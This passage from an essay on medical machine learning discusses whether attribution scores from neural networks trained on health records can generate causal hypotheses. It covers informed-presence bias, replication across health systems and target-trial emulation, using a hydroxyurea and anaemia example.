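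Not everyone accepts that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute in which Janzing and co-authors recommend interventional values almost everywhere, because they think observational values confuse association with causation. Aas and co-authors prefer observational values for managing risk, because interventional values rely on combinations of inputs that never occur.

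Scores that are true to the data do not necessarily identify causes. The 40 genes determined the response because the researchers had programmed the response to depend on them. In hospital records, spreading credit among correlated codes would also give credit to codes that reflect treatments, symptoms and billing habits.

### Scores as a source of hypotheses

The case for using cohort scores in discovery is that they don't have to be right often. An epidemiologist usually studies a few exposures chosen in advance, while a network can search thousands of codes and pick up effects that depend on timing or on other codes. The search could be worthwhile even if only one surprising code in twenty turned out to matter, as long as researchers tested all twenty before anyone acted on them.

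This argument fails if researchers also use the ranking as evidence that the method works. If they count every familiar code as confirmation and every unfamiliar one as a discovery, no ranking could count against the method. Researchers should choose the combining rule before looking at the results, group duplicate codes, check the effect of deleting each candidate, and publish the codes that make no medical sense as well as those that do. Du and colleagues deserve credit for reporting hydroxyurea. They also acknowledge that they did not quantitatively test the faithfulness of their scores.

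To be useful, the ranking should also lead to confirmed risk factors that a simpler search misses. The simpler search calculates an adjusted association between every code and the outcome, which requires no neural network.

A good hypothesis is more specific than a place in a ranking. Rao and colleagues' suggestion that past cancer treatment damages the heart is specific enough, because it includes an exposure, an outcome and a mechanism that others can study.

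### Testing a hypothesis from a ranking

An adjusted analysis is the natural first step, but the usual adjustments may not be enough. Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, studied asthma and diabetes in 454,612 young adults in New York. After adjustment for age, sex, race or ethnicity, insurance, obesity and neighbourhood poverty, the odds of diabetes were 3.01 times as high in people with asthma as in people without it, compared with 1.23 times in a national telephone survey.

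Much of the excess probably came from how often people saw a doctor. Patients with diabetes averaged 45 recorded encounters, compared with 14 for the others, and each encounter is another chance to receive a diagnosis. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* describes this "informed presence" as a key source of bias. When Conderino and colleagues also adjusted for the number of encounters, the ratio fell to 1.42. A network trained on the original records could give asthma a high score for diabetes that correctly reflects the association in those records, even though most of the apparent effect comes from how people use hospitals.

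Either figure could be wrong, because the survey relied on self-reported diagnoses, and adjusting for encounters can introduce a new bias if both diseases lead to more visits. Restricting the analysis to patients with plenty of data is not a simple solution, because requiring complete records selects sicker people. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that severely ill surgical patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones, and about seven times as many with medication orders.

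Replication should use a network trained independently on another health system's records. Placido and colleagues found that their Danish pancreatic cancer model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 on American veterans, while a model trained on the veterans' own records reached 0.78. A code that ranks high in both models is less likely to do so because of one network or one country's billing rules. Ideally, the second system would record the exposure for different reasons. Replication cannot remove a bias that both systems share, such as doctors' tendency to prescribe more inhalers to people with worse asthma.

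Researchers need a causal design to find out whether an exposure causes the outcome. For hydroxyurea, they could imitate a randomised trial using existing records. They would select patients with the same blood disease who could start the drug, compare those who started it with similar patients who did not, and follow both groups from the same date. They would adjust for factors that influenced the prescription, such as earlier haemoglobin levels. They must not exclude patients because of later events. Du and colleagues excluded people who died or started a drug for severe asthma during the follow-up year, and acknowledge that this can bias the cohort towards milder disease.

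Irregular visits complicate such a study because patients tend to have their blood tested when they feel ill. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* emulates a randomised experiment in patients with diabetes in Toronto, using weights to account for the irregular visits. Weighting can still fail if the records omit the reason for a visit or a prescription. Researchers can check for remaining bias by repeating the analysis for an outcome that the drug could not plausibly affect and seeing whether an effect still appears.

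If comparable patients had higher haemoglobin on hydroxyurea than without it, the network's score could still be faithful. The drug would remain a useful predictor of anaemia, but stopping it to prevent anaemia would be a mistake.
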